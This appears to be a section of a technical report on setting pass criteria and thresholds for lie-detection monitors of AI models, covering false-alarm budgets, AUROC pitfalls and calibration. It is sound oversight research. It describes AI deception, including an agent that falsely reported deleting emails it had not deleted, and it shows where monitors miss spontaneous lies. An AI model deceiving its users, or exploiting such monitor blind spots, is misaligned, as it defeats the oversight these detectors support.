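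### Weighing a missed lie against a false alarm

The wanted precision should depend on the costs of the two errors. Let *m* be the harm that catching a lie prevents and *a* the cost of a false alarm. Using the alarm is better than having none if the harm prevented exceeds the cost of the false alarms, which means

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, or *p* > *a*/(*a* + *m*).

If the two costs are equal, more than half the flags must be lies. If a missed lie does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, a precision of just over 5% is enough. Putting the break-even precision into the earlier formula gives

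*f* = *r* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × *m*/*a*.

This also shows how much worse a missed lie must be than a false alarm to justify a given false alarm budget. With 1% lies and a catch rate of 80%, accepting a 5% false alarm rate makes sense only if a missed lie is at least 6.2 times as bad as a false alarm. For a budget of 10%, the ratio is 12.4. These ratios are the minimum for the alarm to be worth using at all, and another threshold may still do better.

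*Removable Defects* (2026) applies an older result, Chow's rule, to systems that must decide whether to act or ask for help. The best threshold depends on how much a false alarm wastes relative to the harm a miss does, which makes it "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". If the same model moves from writing jokes to approving payments, its alarm should probably become more sensitive.

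A false alarm does more harm when the system acts on it automatically. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied the effect of having an outside monitor interrupt a model's reasoning to make it reconsider. Interrupting sound reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B often spoiled it, so the monitor's flags had to be right at least 56% to 59% of the time to improve accuracy overall. In another case, flags that were wrong more than 70% of the time still helped. Two operators with the same alarm could therefore need very different pass criteria.

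The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether the reviewer can check the flagged claim. The National Research Council pointed out that doctors sometimes screen with an imperfect test because they can follow a positive result with a more accurate one, but the polygraph has no such follow-up. A reviewer can quickly check a flagged claim about a public fact, but may have no way to check a model's claim about its own goals.

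### An auditing aid or evidence about beliefs

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie alarms. Under the weak hope, the alarm is one auditing tool among many. A moderate signal is enough, even if the alarm responds to general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically, because auditors can use other tools to follow up its flags. Under the strong hope, the alarm supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal.

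The formulas above suit the weak hope, where the auditor wants to know how many flags are worth reading. Under the strong hope, the auditor mostly needs to know what to conclude when the alarm stays silent. Suppose that half of 100 models have a hidden goal and lie when they deny it, and that the alarm flags 80% of lies and 5% of truths. On average, it will stay silent on 10 liars and 47.5 honest models. A model that passes still has a 17% chance of being a liar, so the auditor cannot claim 95% confidence that it is honest.

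With the same false-alarm rate, the catch rate would have to be 95%. If the auditor had assumed that only 10% of the models were liars, a model that didn't set off an alarm that catches 80% of liars would have a 2.3% chance of being one, but most of that confidence would come from the assumption rather than the alarm.

The two hopes also need different labels. For the weak hope, that the alarm is useful for auditing, it may be enough to show that it helps catch models that behave badly. The strong hope, that the alarm tracks what a model believes, needs labels backed by evidence of those beliefs. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach for current methods. A pass criterion should therefore specify the alarm's intended use, so that nobody later cites a pass for the weak hope as support for the strong one.

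### Minimum standards in medical testing

Medical tests make the same two kinds of error, and medical researchers have been setting limits on them for longer. Korevaar and colleagues advise researchers to set a minimum sensitivity and specificity (for a lie alarm, the catch rate and the share of truths left unflagged) based on what happens to patients after the test. In *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, a test passes only if sensitivity and specificity each meet their own minimum.

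Korevaar and colleagues give the example of children with sore throats. About 35 in 100 have a bacterial infection that needs antibiotics, but doctors were prescribing antibiotics to at least 60 in 100. The researchers wanted a set of rules, based on symptoms, that would bring this down to 40 in 100. Experts thought such a test should catch 80% to 90% of infections. At 85%, about 30 of the 35 infected children would get antibiotics. That left 10 prescriptions for the 65 uninfected children, which required a specificity of about 85%. None of the rules they tested passed.

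The right minimum depends on what the test is for. Korevaar and colleagues say that a first-stage test with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of only 30% could be useful, because it would spare 30% of healthy people further tests while missing one sick person in a thousand. An equally sensitive lie alarm with a false-alarm rate of 70% could likewise be worth using as a quick filter before a slower, better one.

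Reporting rules encourage this kind of planning. STARD 2015, a standard for publishing studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires researchers to report their hypotheses and how they chose the sample size. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, which cover a branch of dentistry, say researchers should define their hypotheses in advance so that they don't search the data for a good result. But Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 published studies in which only 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims.

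### The objection that any bar is arbitrary

An alarm that catches 81% of lies is hardly better than one that catches 79%, yet only the first meets an 80% pass mark. The inputs used to calculate a pass mark are also partly guesses, since nobody knows the base rate of lies or can measure the harm of a missed lie precisely. A critic could reasonably say that the calculation only makes an opinion look exact. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* avoids the problem by declaring a false-alarm budget and reporting the catch rate without a pass mark.

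Medicine has ways to make the choice less arbitrary. In one study, 67 of 84 paediatricians said they would accept missing no more than 5% of streptococcal throat infections. A standard can also come from existing practice. Doctors who rule out a blood clot in the lung without a scan commonly accept up to a 3% risk that a clot appears within three months, because that is the risk after a negative result from an established imaging test. An operator could similarly require a lie alarm to do at least as well as the human spot checks it would replace.

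The pass mark is still somewhat arbitrary, but this does less damage when testers choose it before seeing the results. A mark of 78% is about as defensible as one of 80% if chosen in advance, but lowering it from 80% to 78% after the alarm has scored 79% is not defensible, because the result then determines the standard. Testers should still publish the rates of false alarms and missed lies, so that readers who weigh these errors differently can apply a different mark.

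Failing also doesn't prove that an alarm is useless. Korevaar and colleagues note that the minimum may have been too strict, or the test may be valuable in another role. The tester can propose that role afterwards, but testing the alarm in it requires a new criterion and new data.

Choosing the pass criterion is partly a value judgement. The National Research Council thought elected officials or people they appoint should decide how many loyal employees to accuse for each spy caught. For a lie alarm, the people who will be harmed by missed lies and false alarms should have a say, and the developer should not choose alone.

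### Keeping to the criterion

The tester can't write down everything at once, because the numerical threshold doesn't exist until someone has built the alarm. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, use two forms for this. Researchers complete the first before training, stating the outcome, test data, measures and comparisons. They complete the second before testing, adding the final model, any changes to the plan and whether they have already looked at the test data. For a lie alarm, the label rule and the pass limits belong on the first form and the exact threshold on the second.

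Six doctoral students tried the forms on a prediction task. Several gave vague answers and needed reminding to commit to one option, and one forgot to say how the answers to a survey question would become a yes/no outcome. Three said they would respond to a disappointing test result with steps that involved going back to the test data. The study is very small, but it suggests that researchers can intend to fix a plan in advance and still leave it vague or return to the test data.

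A criterion can be precise enough that no one can dispute whether it was met. For each of its rules, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) gives the statistic, the threshold, the denominator, the treatment of ties and invalid cases, and when the rule was frozen. One rule required a correlation of at least 0.90 between repeated readings by language models, and the result was −0.63.

Testers can also prove when they wrote the criterion. Before collecting data for *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers computed a hash of their criteria (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) and wrote down what they would conclude from a failure. All three of their early criteria failed, and they followed the plan. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) allows researchers to change a criterion if they log the change and the reason, but treats an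 unlogged change as voiding the criterion.

A broken test is different from a failed alarm. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) requires deciding whether the run went as planned before asking whether it met the criteria. Otherwise, a researcher who dislikes a result could decide afterwards that a small fault had spoiled the run.

A near miss shows whether researchers will keep to a criterion they set in advance. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) required its detector to beat simple baselines in at least 12 of 20 subject areas. The detector beat them in 11, and the paper reports a miss even though a less thorough evaluation would have given 13. Gao had required at least 40 positive cases in one test, got 38, and reported that there was too little data instead of adding more.

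### A specimen criterion

Suppose a company's assistant gives 2,000 answers a day, and the company assumes 1% are lies. It judges a missed lie to be at least four times as bad as a needless review, so at least one in five flagged answers should be a lie. For a catch rate of 80%, the formula allows a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The company rounds this down to 3% and can expect about 75 flags a day. All the figures below are invented, but a real criterion could take this form.

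1. The alarm selects answers for a person to read. A pass supports no claim about what the model believes.
2. An answer is a lie if it contradicts what the model said all three times that testers asked the same question without pressure. Honest mistakes count as truthful. Labellers finish their work, and remove answers they can't settle, before anyone sees a score.
3. The alarm is version 1.4 of the probe. It reads layer 20 after the model has finished the answer and before the user sees it.
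4. One answer counts as one unit, however many of its tokens score highly.
5. The sealed test set has 300 lies, 1,000 truthful answers from ordinary use and 300 truthful answers given under pressure. No question appears in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets.
6. A script written beforehand sets the threshold from 1,000 other truthful answers from ordinary use, aiming for 3% false alarms. A score equal to the threshold does not raise a flag.
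7. The alarm passes if it catches at least 80% of the lies and flags at most 3% of the truthful answers from ordinary use. The 95% confidence bound for each rate must meet its limit. Testers report the false-alarm rate under pressure separately.
8. The alarm must also catch at least five percentage points more of the lies than a judge model that reads only the transcript, with the judge's threshold set by the same script.
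9. A missing score counts as an error. If more than 2% of scores are missing, the run is invalid. If fewer than 250 lies remain after labelling, the verdict is "not tested enough".
10. If the alarm passes, the company uses it and provides staff to read 80 flags a day. If it fails, the company publishes the rates and does not use it. A revised alarm needs a new sealed test set.
11. Before scoring, the testers give this text, the alarm, the script and the test set to someone outside the team. They log every later change with a date and a reason, and an unlogged change voids the result.

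## Why good ranking can leave no usable threshold

The specimen criterion requires an alarm to catch at least 80% of lies while flagging at most 3% of truthful answers. An alarm with an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a random lie outscores a random truth 19 times out of 20, could still fail. A threshold that flags 3% of truths sits just below the highest-scoring 3% of them, and the alarm catches only the lies that score above it. Most of the comparisons that make up AUROC are between lies and truths that score much lower than this threshold, and the alarm wouldn't flag those truths at any acceptable threshold.

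### Two bell curves of equal width

In the simplest model, the scores of truths and the scores of lies each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) of the same width. Let *d* be the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that falls below *x*.

Take a random lie's score and subtract a random truth's score. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean *d* and standard deviation √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The lie outscores the truth whenever the difference is above zero, so

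AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2).

To limit false alarms, the tester puts the threshold *z* standard deviations above the mean of the truths. A 5% limit needs a *z* of 1.645 and a 1% limit needs 2.326. The share of lies above that threshold is

catch rate = Φ(*d* − *z*).

An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a *d* of about 2.33. At 5% false alarms, the catch rate is Φ(0.68), or about 75%. At 1%, the threshold is almost equal to the mean score of the lies, so the alarm misses about half of them.

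| AUROC | Caught at 10% false alarms | At 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 46% | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 95% | 90% | 72% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 83% | 58% |

To catch 80% of lies, an alarm needs an AUROC of about 0.961 at a 5% false alarm rate, 0.987 at 1% and 0.997 at 0.1%. The 0.1% rate matters when only one answer in a thousand is a lie, as the limits calculated earlier show. With 0.1% false alarms, even an alarm with an AUROC of 0.99 would miss over 40% of the lies.

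The two curves may also have different widths. If the scores of lies are spread *s* times as widely as those of truths, the formulas become

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√(1 + *s*²)) and catch rate = Φ((*d* − *z*)/*s*).

At a 1% false alarm rate, an alarm with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 75% of lies if lie scores are spread twice as widely as truth scores, but only 16% if they are spread half as widely. A reader can't tell from the AUROC alone which of these cases applies.

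### A tenth of the truths outscore every lie

Scores need not follow bell curves. Suppose 10% of truths score above every lie and the other 90% score below every lie. A random lie scores higher than a random truth 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90.

If a tenth of the truths score higher than every lie, and the lies score just below them, an alarm with a high threshold flags only truths. A tester who allows 5% false alarms has to stop lowering the threshold halfway through that tenth, before catching any lies. A threshold slightly below the whole tenth would catch every lie but exceed the false-alarm limit.

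A smaller group of truths can also leave no usable threshold if the limit on false alarms is stricter. If 2% of truths outscore every lie and the rest score below every lie, the AUROC is 0.98, but the alarm catches no lies at a 1% false alarm rate. The group might consist of honest answers about hidden goals, if the alarm responds to the subject as well as to lying. Collecting more calibration data would not help, because any threshold low enough to catch lies also flags these truths. The developer has to make these truths score lower or use the alarm where they don't come up.

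In the reverse case, a tenth of the lies score below every truth and the rest score above every truth. The AUROC is again 0.90, but this alarm catches 90% of lies with no false alarms, so it would pass the specimen criterion that the previous alarm would fail.

But the lies such an alarm misses may be the ones the operator cares about most. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) split a model's deceptive answers by whether the prompt contained an added instruction to deceive. The detector separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but could barely detect deception that arose without an instruction.

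Suppose that 90% of the lies in a test are instructed and 10% are spontaneous. The alarm separates the instructed lies from truths perfectly but can't distinguish the spontaneous ones from truths. The AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. At 5% false alarms, the alarm catches 90.5% of all the lies but only 5% of the spontaneous ones. The AUROC and the overall catch rate both look good, so the tester has to report the catch rate for each kind of lie.

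### Two topics with different score ranges

An alarm can also rank perfectly within every topic and still have no threshold that works for all of them. Suppose it gives these scores to questions about history and to questions about the model's own goals:

| Topic | Truths | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| History | 10 to 20 | 30 to 40 |
| The model's goals | 50 to 60 | 70 to 80 |

The AUROC is 1 on each topic, but honest answers about goals score higher than lies about history. If half the honest answers and half the lies come from each topic, a threshold of 25 catches every lie but flags half the honest answers. A threshold of 65 flags no honest answers but misses half the lies. No other threshold lowers one error rate without raising the other.

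Pooling all the answers gives an AUROC of 0.75, because a quarter of the pairs match a lie about history with a truth about goals, and the lie scores lower in all of them. Calculating AUROC separately for each topic and averaging the results gives 1.

The pooled figure can be misleading too. If goal questions make up a tenth of the truths and a tenth of the lies, the pooled AUROC is 0.91. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold has to stay above the honest answers about goals, so the alarm catches only the lies about goals, which are 10% of all lies.

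Setting the threshold at 25 for one topic and 65 for the other would remove every error. Using two thresholds requires a reliable way to recognise the topic of each answer when the alarm is in use, and enough truthful answers on each topic to set its threshold. This problem differs from one where a single threshold would work for both topics but the tester has set it in the wrong place.

### What a high AUROC guarantees

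AUROC puts some limits on how badly an alarm can do. Let *J* be the largest value, across all thresholds, of the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, the gap is largest when the catch rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, so *J* is 0.90.

At any false-alarm rate *f*, the catch rate can be no higher than *f* + *J*, by the definition of *J*, and no higher than 1. The ROC curve therefore has to stay under a line that starts at height *J*, climbs to 1 when *f* reaches 1 − *J*, and then runs flat. The space above that line is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − *J*. The whole square has an area of 1, so

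AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − *J*)²/2.

Solving for *J* gives

*J* ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)).

With an AUROC of 0.95, *J* is at least 0.68, so balanced accuracy at the best threshold, which is (1 + *J*)/2, is at least 0.84. If an alarm has an AUROC of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy near 0.5 on the same answers, its threshold is in the wrong place, because a much better one exists. However, knowing that a good threshold exists for those answers doesn't help a tester find it beforehand.

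It also says nothing about how many false alarms the good threshold produces. Another bound deals with that. Suppose the alarm catches a share *c* of the lies at a false-alarm rate of *f*. An ROC curve never goes down, so its height is at most *c* to the left of *f* and at most 1 to the right. The area under it is therefore at most *cf* + (1 − *f*), which gives

AUROC ≤ 1 − *f*(1 − *c*), or *c* ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/*f*.

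| AUROC | Best balanced accuracy is at least | Catch rate at 5% false alarms is at least | At 1% is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.995 | 0.95 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 98% | 90% |

An alarm's AUROC must exceed 0.99 to guarantee that it catches any lies at a 1% false alarm rate. Real alarms usually catch more than the guaranteed minimum, but a tester who relies on that is assuming something about how the scores are distributed.

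Similar reasoning shows when an AUROC is too low for any threshold to pass. If an alarm catches a share *c* of the lies at a false-alarm rate of *f*, its ROC curve stays at or above *c* at all higher false-alarm rates, so its AUROC is at least *c*(1 − *f*). For a criterion of 80% caught at 5% false alarms, that minimum is 0.76, and no threshold can pass if the AUROC is lower. Some threshold must pass if the AUROC is 0.99 or more, but a value between 0.76 and 0.99 doesn't settle whether one does.

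Most published AUROCs for lie alarms, including those quoted earlier for semantic entropy and for models grading themselves, fall in that middle range. The probe for hidden goals by Hollinsworth and colleagues is an exception. Its AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a catch rate of at least 83% at 3% false alarms, and the probe actually caught 94%.

### Catch rates measured at low false-alarm rates

Probe experiments show how far real scores depart from the bell-curve model. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect deception, high-stakes requests and sycophancy. They varied how the probe computes its weights and how it combines tokens, and reported AUROC and the catch rate at 1% false alarms. The last column gives the catch rate that bell curves of equal width would produce at the same AUROC.

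| Target and type of probe | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Bell-curve figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, difference of means | 0.962 | 39.8% | 57% |
| High-stakes requests, logistic regression on the last token | 0.968 | 68.4% | 62% |
| Sycophancy on an unfamiliar subject, learned weighting of tokens | 0.861 | 5.0% | 21% |
| Deception in role-play, logistic regression | 0.706 | 7.8% | 6% |

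The probes in the first two rows have nearly the same AUROC, but one catches 29 percentage points more than the other. Both were scored on the same test set, and the 1% point comes from that set's own curve, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the difference. The sycophancy probe catches less than a quarter of what the model predicts.

The probe with the highest AUROC did not always catch the most positive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. On real conversations that Bajwa and Poesio had not used in training, the high-stakes probe with the highest AUROC, 0.774, caught 5.1% of positive cases at that rate. A probe with an AUROC of 0.755 caught 7.3%, and one with an AUROC of 0.686 caught 5.5%. A researcher choosing among these three by AUROC would have picked the one that caught the fewest, though all three would be nearly useless at that limit.

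Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to lying in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for example with a conflicting order from someone in authority or a corrupted file. A judge model compared what each agent told the user with the record of its actions. In one case, an agent used up its quota of email searches, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every message it was asked to. The judge labelled explicit false claims of this kind "falsification".

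The researchers replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. They gave each run the score of its highest-scoring token. They tested the falsification probe on 37 runs with a falsification and 295 without. They also tested an alarm that combined this probe with probes for concealment and evasive wording.

| Target | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
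|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three kinds | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

If the scores of honest and falsified turns followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 would catch 71%, 79% and 89% of the falsifications at these limits. The real probe does far worse at the strict limits and better at the loose one. This looks more like the example with the stubborn tenth, but with a smaller group of honest turns outscoring most of the falsifications. Moving the limit from 1% to 2% triples the catch rate, so an operator's choice between these two limits would matter more here than most improvements to the probe.

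The probe caught seven of only 37 falsifications (18.9%), so one more or one fewer catch would change the rate by 2.7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also counted catches per run but set the false-alarm limits per neutral turn. Because runs averaged 16 turns, the share of honest runs flagged may be higher than the limits suggest.

If the AUROC compares whole runs, the bound from the last section implies that the probe flagged at most (1 − 0.979)/(1 − *c*) of the runs without a falsification. That is about 2.6% at the strictest threshold and 4.9% at the middle one. The bound gives no limit at the loosest threshold, where the probe caught 100% of falsifications, so the probe could also have flagged many runs without one.

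Gao measured the same gap in three monitors for things other than lying, with thresholds fixed before the test. One had to recognise high-stakes inputs, another to predict whether a model would refuse a request, and the third was the alarm for planted instructions described earlier. The first two combined activations with features of the text.

| Target | AUROC | Caught at the 5% budget | At the 10% budget |
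|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |

Both monitors missed the required 80% at both false-alarm budgets, partly because the thresholds were set cautiously. On high-stakes inputs, the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms produced only 0.7% on the test, and the one meant to allow 10% produced 2.3%. A less cautious threshold would probably have caught more, so this result doesn't rule out a threshold that passes.

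The refusal result is stronger evidence. Gao also tried a less cautious threshold on an activations-only version of that monitor. At the 5% budget, it still caught only 74.8%, which Gao attributes mainly to overlap between the scores. At the 10% budget, it caught 81.3% but also flagged 11.4% of the answers it should have left alone.

The third monitor is the most striking example but the hardest to interpret. Despite an AUROC of 0.922, it caught none of 38 cases at the 5% false-alarm budget and 10.5% of them at the 10% budget. Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts at a task, whereas the catch rate covered whole cases of up to ten attempts, with the highest score in each case determining whether the alarm went off. The monitor raised no false alarms at either budget, so a lower threshold might have caught more cases with an acceptable number of false alarms. The result shows that a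 high AUROC didn't make the chosen threshold useful, but it doesn't show that every threshold would have failed.

Two monitors with similar AUROCs can also differ widely in how much they catch at the same budget. On the high-stakes inputs, a monitor that read only the text had an AUROC of 0.940, less than 0.02 below that of a combined monitor that also used activations. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor caught 37.8% and the combined monitor caught 64.2%, although both flagged under 1% of ordinary inputs.

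### Partial AUROC

One response is to measure ranking only in the part of the curve that an operator could use. Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve from a false-alarm rate of zero up to a chosen limit α. Dividing it by α puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

partial AUROC = (area under the curve from 0 to α)/α.

Dividing the area under the ROC curve between false-alarm rates of 0 and α by α gives the average catch rate over that range. This average is also the probability that a random lie outscores a truth drawn at random from the highest-scoring share α of the truths. Some researchers report the area without dividing by α, so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

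In the example with twenty answers, the top 20% of truths are the two that scored 83 and 58. Two lies scored above 83. Six scored above 58, and a seventh tied with it, which counts as half. The lie therefore scores higher in 8.5 of the 20 pairs, so the partial AUROC up to 20% is 0.425, less than half the full AUROC of 0.865.

Partial AUROC also distinguishes the two alarms that tied at an AUROC of 0.90. Up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, it is 0 for the alarm that scores a tenth of the truths above every lie, and 0.90 for the one that misses a tenth of the lies.

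Developers can train an alarm to maximise partial AUROC, the area under only part of the curve, instead of the full area. Gao tried this on the refusal monitor, using false-alarm rates up to 10%. Overall ranking got worse, with the full AUROC falling from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% false-alarm limit, the catch rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the measured false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

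This can happen because the two kinds of training reward different comparisons. Training for full AUROC rewards scoring a lie above a very low-scoring truth, even when both score well below the threshold. Training for partial AUROC can get some of those pairs wrong in order to score more lies above the highest-scoring truths.

The experiment was exploratory, since Gao had already seen results on the test data. A separate version, fixed beforehand for the 5% budget, lowered the catch rate from 71.9% to 57.4%. So the experiment shows that AUROC and the catch rate can move in opposite directions, but not that this kind of training reliably helps.

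Partial AUROC also depends on very few answers. The top 5% of 100 truths is only five, so one odd answer among them can change it a lot. And because partial AUROC up to 5% is an average, it can hide that an alarm does well at 4% false alarms but badly at 1%. For a verdict at a fixed limit, the catch rate at that limit is easier to interpret.

### The case for AUROC

AUROC is still a sensible metric for comparing representations when researchers have no particular use in mind. *Beyond Liars' Bench* examined how well lies and truths separate at different depths of a model, and whether sparse features, which try to split activations into distinct concepts, separate them better than the raw activations. A false-alarm limit suited to a chatbot would have been arbitrary for that comparison.

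Its results also show why a fixed threshold can be worse than none. The researchers ran several probes with a default threshold of 0.5 on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects.

| Probe, early layer | AUROC | Catch rate at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 96% |
| Truth2D, which separates truth from negation | 0.64 | 39% |
| Difference of means | 0.62 | 0% |

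The three probes rank about equally badly by AUROC, although the first catches far more lies than the last. The first probe must therefore also have raised many false alarms. The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates for these probes, but the first probe's AUROC implies a minimum. An alarm that catches a share *c* of the lies with a false-alarm rate of *f* has an AUROC of at least *c*(1 − *f*). The first probe caught 96% of the lies with an AUROC of 0.64, so its false-alarm rate was at least about a third.

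Bajwa and Poesio give a related reason for using AUROC. Scores from logistic regression centre on zero, but raw scores from a difference of means do not, so the same numerical threshold means different things for the two probes. It can also mean different things on familiar and unfamiliar data. This is a good reason not to compare probes at a shared raw threshold, but a weaker reason to leave out catch rates, because a tester can set each probe's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, as Bajwa and Poesio do for their results at 1%.

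AUROC also works with smaller tests. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception tests has only 27 honest answers, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 3.7%. They leave the 1% column blank for that test but still report an AUROC of 0.992 for their best probe, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.00. Early in a project, when labelled lies are scarce, AUROC may be the only useful figure. If it is below the pass criterion's minimum, the developer can drop the alarm without collecting a larger test set.

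They also cite the argument that monitoring depends on ranking anyway. An operator might set no threshold and have staff read as many of the most suspicious answers as they have time for each day, so that only the order of the scores matters. But AUROC measures the order of the whole list, including the answers staff never reach.

The chatbot in the earlier example gives 10,000 answers a day, 100 of them lies, and staff read the 100 answers with the highest scores. If the AUROC is 0.90 and the scores of lies and truths form bell curves of equal width, staff would find about 27 lies. With the alarm that gives its highest scores to a tenth of the truths, all 100 answers they read would be truthful. With the alarm that ranks nine tenths of the lies above every truth, they would find 90 lies.

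## Setting the threshold from truthful answers

An alarm that must pass or hold back each answer as it arrives needs a threshold, though staff who read the day's most suspicious answers can manage without one. A tester can set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate from truthful answers alone, because that rate depends only on how truthful answers score. The tester then measures how many lies score above the threshold.

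### From a frozen alarm to a frozen threshold

The tester first freezes the alarm. For a probe, this means fixing its weights, the layer and tokens it reads, and how it combines them into one score. For a judge model, it means fixing the model version and the prompt. Any later change shifts the scores, so the old threshold no longer has a known false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues chose layers and other settings on 3,000 answers, with different questions and prompts from those used for the roughly 5,000 answers in their evaluation.

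Next, the tester sets aside truthful answers that the alarm was not trained on. Training lowers the alarm's scores on the truthful answers it uses, so a threshold set on those answers would probably be too low and cause too many false alarms in use. In the experiment on planted instructions, Gao used 345 cases for training, 119 for calibration and 119 for the test, and no user task appeared in more than one part.

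The tester then scores the calibration answers the same way the alarm would score answers in use. One of Cooney and colleagues' probes reads the model's reply to "did you lie in the last message?", so they asked the same question after each of the ordinary chat answers they used to set its threshold.

The tester has to settle any doubts about which calibration answers are truthful before seeing their scores. A lie mislabeled as truthful will tend to score high and raise the threshold, so the alarm catches fewer lies but raises no additional false alarms. If the tester looks at the scores first and then drops the highest-scoring answers as probable lies, the threshold falls, and the alarm may exceed its allowed false-alarm rate.

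Finally, the tester applies the rule in the pass criterion, records the threshold and scores the test set once. Gao stored a hash of the thresholds before opening the test set, so anyone can check that they did not change.

### Rules for choosing the number

The simplest rule is to use a default threshold, often 0.5, on the probability of lying that logistic regression gives each answer. That probability depends on how common lies were in the training data. If half the training examples were lies but only 1% of answers in use are, an answer that scores 0.5 has about a 1% chance of being a lie. It would need to score 0.99 to have an even chance.

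A fixed threshold on a judge model's grade has the same weakness. Cooney and colleagues set theirs at 8 out of 10 by judgement rather than by tuning it on data. On prompted lies, the judge's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.52 to 0.99 depending on the model under test. These figures don't show how much of the variation came from the threshold, but a threshold of 8 doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

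Another rule is to choose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. This rule treats a percentage point of false alarms as being as bad as a percentage point of missed lies, and it sets no limit on the false-alarm rate. *Assessing the reliability of cellular decision making*, a study of how cells detect a signalling molecule, used an equivalent rule, which produced 3% false alarms in normal cells and 21% in cells lacking one gene. With false alarms fixed at 10% instead, the detection rates were 99% and 67%, respectively.

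An operator who knows the base rate and the cost of each error can minimise the expected cost per answer:

cost = (share of truths × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) + (share of lies × miss rate × cost of a missed lie).

This rule is the best one if its inputs are right, but the threshold moves whenever the inputs change. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with two bell curves. When the cases to be caught become twice as common as the others, the threshold that gives the fewest errors falls to 0.65 and the false alarm rate rises to 25.7%. A threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate does not change.

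The next table adds lies to that example. The scores of truths and lies follow bell curves of equal width with means two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Thresholds are measured in standard deviations above the mean score of the truths.

| Rule | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84% |
| Lowest cost, 1% lies, both errors equally bad | 3.30 | 0.05% | 10% |
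| Lowest cost, 1% lies, a missed lie 19 times as bad | 1.83 | 3.4% | 57% |
| False alarms limited to 5% | 1.64 | 5% | 64% |

All four rows describe the same alarm. The second rule makes the fewest errors overall, but it misses nine out of ten lies.

The last row is a percentile rule. The tester takes the allowed false-alarm rate, already determined by the costs and base rate, and sets the threshold so that this share of truthful answers scores above it. The threshold would be exact if the tester could score every truthful answer the model will give. With a sample, it may be too low or too high.

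Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, measured how often the plain percentile fails. They simulated 1,000 datasets from the two bell curves in the table. Each dataset had 1,000 scores, about half of them from the group that should not be flagged. In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of that group. The true false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in about half the datasets. Averaging the rate over five parts of the data, a common precaution called cross-validation, did no better.

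### Why the test answers can't set the threshold

In all of those datasets, the false-alarm rate measured on the data that set the threshold was at most 5%. A tester who set the threshold at a percentile of the test answers and then reported the false-alarm rate on the same answers would only repeat the target. If the test had 100 truthful answers, the true false-alarm rate would average 5.9%, and it would be above 10% about one time in twenty.

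Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy can make even a useless alarm look informative. Suppose an alarm gives completely random scores, so that its true balanced accuracy is 50% at any threshold. The tester tries every threshold on the test answers and reports the best. With *n* truths and *n* lies, the average result is

½ + (1/4*n*) × (2^(2*n*)/C(2*n*, *n*) − 1),

where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*.

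| Truths and lies in the test | Average best balanced accuracy of a random alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 of each | 62% |
| 50 of each | 56% |
| 500 of each | 52% |

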